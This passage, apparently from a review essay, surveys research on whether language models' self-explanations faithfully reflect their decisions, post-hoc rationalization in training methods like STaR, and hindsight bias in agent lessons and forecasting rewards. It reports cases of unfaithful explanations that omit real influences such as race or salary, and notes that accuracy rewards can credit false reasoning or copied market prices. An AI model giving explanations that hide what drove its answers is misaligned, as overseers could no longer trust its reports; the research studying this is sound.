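Models' own explanations helped observers more than outsiders' explanations did in every family, even when the outsiders were stronger models. If only general knowledge and clear writing mattered, the stronger outsiders' explanations should have helped more. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small. Outsiders' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so observers could get most of the help from any capable model that agreed with the answer.

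Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted that the woman in the sales job would leave, but its explanation emphasized her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. Its answer stayed the same after the researchers altered the question. Observers that read GPT-5.2's explanation predicted that both models would change their answers, and observers that read Claude's predicted that neither would. Both groups were right only about the model whose explanation they had read.

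Claude, like every other outsider, was explaining its own answer rather than GPT-5.2's. So the comparison shows that models can give the same answer for different reasons, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't discover GPT-5.2's reasons. A harder test would let the outsider study many of GPT-5.2's answers before explaining one of them.

The advantage could also come from something other than self-observation. Most of the models had written out reasoning that they could consult when explaining their answers. The Gemma 3 models had not, and their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 percentage points, though still statistically significant. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. An explanation that comes first can influence the answer, so it may predict the model's behaviour even if the model has observed nothing about itself.

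Another possibility is that the explanations reveal a model's general opinions. If GPT-5.2 thinks that new employees are the most likely to leave, that opinion could shape its original answer, its explanation and its answer to the altered question. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by drawing on general beliefs like this. Researchers could check by asking GPT-5.2 in a separate conversation what usually makes people leave their jobs, then giving observers that reply instead of the explanation. If the reply helped just as much, researchers would not need to assume that the model knew how it had reached this particular answer.

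### Asking a model what would change its answer

A model that knew its own criteria well should be able to say what change to a question would reverse its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. In one task, the models judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's answers for all 1,600 combinations, so they knew where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a house so that its own answer would be reversed, and showed it the altered house in a new conversation to see whether its answer changed.

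Suppose a model estimates that a 2,000-square-foot house is worth less than $1.5 million but would change its answer at 4,000 square feet. If its explanation gives 10,000 square feet as a size that would change the answer, the explanation is true but reveals little about where the answer changes. If it gives 2,500, the explanation sounds informative but is false.

The models made both kinds of mistake. With no limit on the size of the change, OpenAI's o3 always reversed its answer, but it went much further than necessary. It overshot by an average of 16% of the full range of the data on questions about income, 42% on questions about houses and 50% on questions about heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time.

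When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models often changed too little. On the income questions, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from an average of 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all three subjects, the models found the smallest effective change only 14.9% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed changes failed with every wording, so unstable answers were not the main problem. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four houses in a separate test. In 30 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model would be judging the house. Telling it to predict its own answers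 raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to rewrite questions to produce a chosen answer. A Llama model correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, and it changed one quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, but when the model was given that problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

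When the researchers simply asked for a rewritten mathematics problem, as in this example, the models' versions led them to the chosen answer at most 13% of the time. Telling the models to first identify the parts of the problem behind their answer and change only those raised Mistral Small's success rate from 0% to over 70%, but the other models stayed at 10% or below. The models did much better on some other tasks, such as judging whether film reviews were positive, so part of the failure comes from weak arithmetic rather than a lack of self-knowledge. When Mistral Small answered its rewritten mathematics problems with the simple request still visible, instead of in a new conversation, its success rate rose from 0% to 86%, perhaps because the request showed which answer it was supposed to give.

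These failures are compatible with the finding that explanations help observers. Observers could tell from GPT-5.2's remark about the woman's short time at the company which way a longer stay would push its answer, but not how many years it would take to change it. The direction alone is often enough for observers to predict correctly, but naming the smallest effective change requires knowing the exact point at which the answer changes.

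### Human observers

People may gain much less from explanations than AI observers do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale. Some of that rise may have come from considering the same question twice.

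The participants also wrote their reasons. They predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that clearly applied to the altered question. At other times, a persuasive detail misled them. One participant noticed that GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used AI observers. Strong observers improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. The observers could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, an AI observer made the same prediction as the people only about 60% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this agreement is too low to treat AI observers as substitutes for people.

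### How the choice of altered questions affects the score

Hong and Roth altered each question in seven ways. The table shows the human observers' accuracy for each kind of alteration, based on 100 predictions each, and the NSG calculated from those figures.

| Alteration | Without explanations | With explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a relevant fact | 76% | 82% | 25% |
| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | 17% |
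| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −5% |

The ranking is uncertain because there were so few predictions. But the same four-point gain gives an NSG of 17% for replaced terms and 6% for reversed assumptions, because observers had much more room to improve on reversed assumptions. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look better or worse by choosing different alterations.

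Observers can succeed on an altered question that is almost the same as the original by assuming that the answer stays the same, while the explanation may no longer apply to a very different question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* retells an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so an observer has to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation. The study also found that NSG for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the altered questions differed more from the originals.

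For its main results, the study mostly used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later, which came up when the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one feature at a time. But changing two features together makes it harder to tell which one mattered. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the woman was Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two changed its answer.

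### Prediction without a cause, and a cause without prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should make anyone who reads it better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This is reasonable to expect of many explanations, but an explanation that improves predictions is not necessarily faithful, just as a falling barometer helps people predict a storm without causing it.

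Suppose a model uses salary to predict whether employees will leave, but its explanation cites seniority. In real records, junior staff usually earn less than executives, so an observer that relies on seniority will predict the model's answers well. Researchers could expose the mistake by asking about an executive with a very low salary, but the study gives this combination as an example of an unrealistic question to avoid. Realistic questions better show how the model will behave in use, but they can fail to reveal which of two correlated factors it relies on.

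Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, provide evidence that an explanation can help predict answers it had no part in producing. Three small open models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 percentage points when it read Llama's step-by-step reasoning. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, although Llama's reasoning could not have been a report of how those models reached their answers. The reasoning probably helped mainly by pointing out what the passage said. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage did not mention the office in the altered question.

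Other kinds of explanation helped less:

| What GPT-5 mini read | Improvement in accuracy for the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The word in the passage that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

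The influential sentences and words came from a method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the model's output changes. This suggests that the words did influence the answer, but knowing them was almost useless to the observer. An explanation can identify a cause and still leave out the context needed for a prediction.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped observers more than their chains of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so observers may have had trouble finding the important parts of the longer text.

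A truthful explanation may also fail to help observers predict a model's choices because those choices are arbitrary. In one moral dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, no observer could have used it to predict the next choice reliably. The test could detect such an explanation only if the model answered the same question many times.

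Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a model's self-description as faithful when it matches what the model does. They distinguish descriptions of behaviour, such as which requests a model would refuse, from descriptions of internal mechanisms, such as where in its network it retrieves the country Paris is in. Researchers can test a claim about refusals by making the requests. They can test the claim about Paris by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a sentence about Rome and checking whether the answer changes from France to Italy. An observer without access to the network might learn nothing useful from a correct description of where the retrieval happens.

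Pres and colleagues also point out that developers can produce this agreement by changing either the model's description or its behaviour. A model that learned to follow its stated rules more strictly would get a higher NSG without getting better at observing itself. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know how the model will assess the next patient. But an investigator who suspects that gender influenced GPT-5.2's choice in the car dilemma would do better to give the model both versions of the dilemma many times and compare the answers than to rely on an average NSG.

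## What models learn from reasons written with the answer in view

Some training methods deliberately produce post-hoc reasons. A developer gives a model a question and its correct answer, has it write reasoning that leads to the answer, and then trains a model to produce that reasoning from the question alone. The trained model won't be given the answer when it is used, so the training helps only if the reasoning contains steps that could have led to the answer without knowing it beforehand.

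### Showing a model the answers it missed

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, developed an early version of this method. They began with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a few worked examples, then repeated four steps:

1. The model reasons through each training question and answers it.
2. Where it was wrong, the researchers add the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning.
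3. They keep all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer and delete the hints.
4. They train the original model on this collection and use the result for the next round.

They call writing reasons towards a given answer "rationalization". Without it, the model would learn only from questions it could already answer.

Fischhoff's maze helps explain why a model can learn from reasons written with the answer in view. Someone who starts at the exit still finds a real route, even if they never learn which turnings to avoid. In arithmetic, the model wrote out its sums digit by digit, and a wrong step usually led to a wrong total, so filtering out wrong totals removed most bad reasoning. One round of training with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

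The hints also helped with common-sense questions, but hardly at all with school mathematics problems:

| What GPT-J learned from | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Its own reasoning, without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| Its own reasoning, with hints for missed questions | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The mathematics result is a weak test of hints, because hinted reasoning covered only 0.5% of the training problems.

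Checking for a correct answer is a poor way to filter reasoning when the model can copy the answer from a hint. For a common-sense question about where a town's courthouse is likely to be, the hint was "center of town". The model wrote that "the capital city is the location of the capital of a state" and concluded that the answer was the center of town. Zelikman and colleagues noted that the hinted reasoning sometimes looked more like filling in a template than reasoning, but they judged it generally about as good as what the model wrote without hints. They also acknowledged that a trained model might choose an answer immediately and then write a justification for it.

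They warned that questions with two possible answers produce many poor rationales. Wen and colleagues suspected that this had happened when their model trained on its own reasoning about pairs of research ideas.

### Measuring how much the answer shaped the reasoning

Developers often have good answers without any record of the reasoning behind them, so they have a model write reasoning for every answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied this using questions that people had put to chatbots and full replies from a strong model. They measured how much the reasoning depended on the reply in three ways:

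- Lexical anchoring is the share of the reply's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, leaving out words already in the question.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain a model becomes about each next token of the reasoning when it can see the reply.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much the reasoning reduces a model's surprise at the reply. If the reply averages 2 bits of surprise per token given only the question, and 1.2 bits given the reasoning as well, the score is 0.4.

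High probabilistic anchoring is not always a fault, since sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring comes closer to testing whether the model would have written different reasoning for a different reply.

Peng and colleagues scaled the scores between reasoning written without the reply, at the low end, and a copy of the reply, at the high end:

| How the model wrote the reasoning | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
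|---|---|---|---|
| With the reply visible | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| With an instruction not to reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| From an outline | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of telltale words but made the reasoning depend more on the answer at each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which makes them keep checking for the thought. This is only an analogy, but Christian and Mazor's models also gave answers less like those they would give without knowing someone's race and gender when told to ignore those details.

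The outline method worked better. The model first lists steps by their function, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and summarizes them without giving results ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). It then writes the full reasoning from this outline. The reply remains visible throughout, so the method reduces the reasoning's dependence on the reply but does not remove it.

Peng and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3-8B on each kind of reasoning. They tested it on open-ended requests, graduate-level science and competition mathematics:

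| Reasoning used for training | Open-ended requests | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Written with the reply visible | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Written with an instruction to hide the answer | 51.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Written from an outline | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Written from an outline by a model trained to do so | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

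The mathematics score fell by more than half after ordinary training on reasoning written with the reply visible. Peng and colleagues think the model learned a confident, direct style that fails when the answer isn't known in advance. But they also note that the training questions included little mathematics this difficult, and every version lost at least 25 points. Without a version trained on reasoning written in the normal way, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the reply being visible.

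They did make that comparison for open-ended requests, with a smaller training set. Training on normal reasoning gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with the reply visible and 48.2 for reasoning from an outline. On those requests, seeing the reply lowered the score only slightly, and using an outline more than made up for the loss.

### Lessons from luck

AI agents can also learn without further training, by saving lessons from past runs and reading them later. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons pass on the effects of chance. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent had a routine task, such as making a backup, and two tools for it. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

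Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used one of the tools and assigned it a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and chose which tool to use first in the next run. The table shows how often 11 models chose the worse tool:

| Saved note | After a chance failure of the better tool | After a lucky success of the worse tool |
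|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from that result | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The failure was almost no reason to switch tools. In one setting, the better tool had succeeded in 210 of 240 runs and the other in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 87.5% to 87.1%, still well above the other tool's 60.4%.

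Some of the switches were still defensible. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the logs that stated that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where an agent could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still faulty. Even there, the lesson contained no new evidence, because the agent already knew about the failure.

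Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one case, Qwen's lesson was to try the other backup tool "in the same run" if the first one failed. That is sensible advice within a run, but the new session used it to choose the first tool for the next run. In another lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 called a single failure "expected variance" and recommended keeping the more reliable tool.

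The instructions for writing lessons may be partly to blame. They came from a published agent system, ReasoningBank, and after a failure they have the model work out why the run failed, as if there must be a reason other than chance. Nakayashiki tried two changes:

- Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, which guards against outcome bias, reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%.
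- Using the same instructions after successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, reduced them to 3.1%.

Every failure in the experiment was due to chance, so it does not show whether these changes would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

### Post-mortems of past mergers

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, used hindsight more carefully, to train a model that forecasts whether announced company takeovers will go through. They collected 1,648 deals announced from 2022 to 2025 and set aside the 404 announced from February 2025 onwards as a test. For the earlier deals, they did the following:

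1. An AI agent with access to the whole history of a deal wrote a post-mortem, including which early signs had proved informative.
2. Another model wrote a report as if on a date before the outcome. It could cite only facts available by then, and used the post-mortem only to decide which of them deserved attention.
3. GPT-4o trained on these reports, together with target probabilities.

Each target probability was a weighted average of the outcome and the chance of success implied by share prices. Suppose a deal collapsed, but share prices soon after its announcement had implied only a 10% chance of collapse. For an early forecast, the target probability of collapse would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%, so the model would not learn that the collapse had been certain.

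Jajal and colleagues wrote no post-mortems for the test deals, used only models whose knowledge ended before the test period, and kept the forecasting system off the open web. Any hindsight in the training reports therefore could not reveal how the test deals turned out. These are the Brier scores on those deals, weighted so that good and bad outcomes for shareholders count equally:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
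|---|---|
| GPT-4o without this training | 0.201 |
| Market prices, adjusted for past errors | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o trained without post-mortems | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o trained with post-mortems | 0.151 |

The post-mortems clearly helped, but nearly all of the improvement over the untrained GPT-4o was in calibration. The part of the score that reflects how well the model told good deals from bad ones barely changed (0.111 before training and 0.112 after). Jajal and colleagues caution that this measure is coarse.

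The trained model's reports also covered 50.2% of the important points on checklists for each deal, compared with 21.5% for the untrained model's. Some of that gain may come from length, since the trained model averaged 33 claims per report and the untrained one averaged nine.

### Rewarding only the forecast

Other developers reward only the accuracy of the model's forecast, without constraining its reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. They used questions with short answers, such as names or places, because wrong reasoning would too often earn a reward on yes-or-no questions.

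The reward combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score. For an answer given with 60% confidence, the Brier part is 1 − (0.6 − 1)² = 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.6² = −0.36 if it is wrong. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the better-scoring attempts and their reasoning more likely. After training on events up to April 2025, the model matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August.

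This kind of reward credits reasoning for the forecast that follows it, even if the reasons are false or had no effect on the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model usually gave the same answer without its reasoning. In such cases, training could improve the forecasts without improving the reasons. A model can also earn the reward by copying a market price, which is why *Do Your Own Research* (2026) hides market prices during training.

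Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked 150 forecasting attempts by leading agents on 30 questions. Attempts with faulty reasoning were correct about as often as those without detected faults. The researchers therefore had another model grade the reasoning without being given the outcome, using criteria such as its use of evidence and whether its probabilities were justified. Attempts that fabricated a fact received the lowest possible reward.

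On 126 prediction-market questions, Chai and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.221 at first and 0.162 after it learned to keep structured notes. Training on the grades then lowered the score to 0.147 with one algorithm and 0.160 with another. The market's score was 0.134. Most of the improvement came before the training on grades. Chai and colleagues did not train a matching model on accuracy alone, so their results don't show which reward works better.

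These methods select for different qualities in an explanation. STaR keeps reasoning that ends in the right answer, and an accuracy reward reinforces reasoning that comes before a good forecast. Chai and colleagues' grades reward reasoning that another model rates as sound. The merger reports emphasise early facts that seemed important once the outcome was known, so they are the most exposed to hindsight bias. For example, if a deal with a 90% chance of success collapses, whoever writes the post-mortem will still look for a warning sign.

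### Many cases, scored on new ones

A single outcome is a poor guide to the quality of a forecast, even with a fair scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 90% will score better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. Over many such events, though, the 90% forecasts do worse, with an average Brier score of 0.25 compared with 0.21 for the 70% forecasts (lower is better).

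Someone explaining a collapsed merger afterwards may blame a hostile shareholder, but a model trained on hundreds of deals also learns from those that went through despite one. When Jajal and colleagues trained on half as many deals, the Brier score worsened from 0.151 to 0.177.

Using market prices as targets is another way to reduce the influence of chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of heavily traded prediction markets than from final outcomes. But a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes.

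A model must be tested on new cases because it can overfit the old ones. The new cases should resemble those in which people will use the model. Peng and colleagues' outline method looked good on open-ended requests, but the same training made the model much worse at competition mathematics.

Lessons drawn in hindsight are reliable when they come from many cases, including cases that turned out as expected, and when developers keep only the lessons that improve forecasts of new cases. Some of Nakayashiki's agents followed a lesson drawn from a single run, even though they had access to hundreds of past runs.
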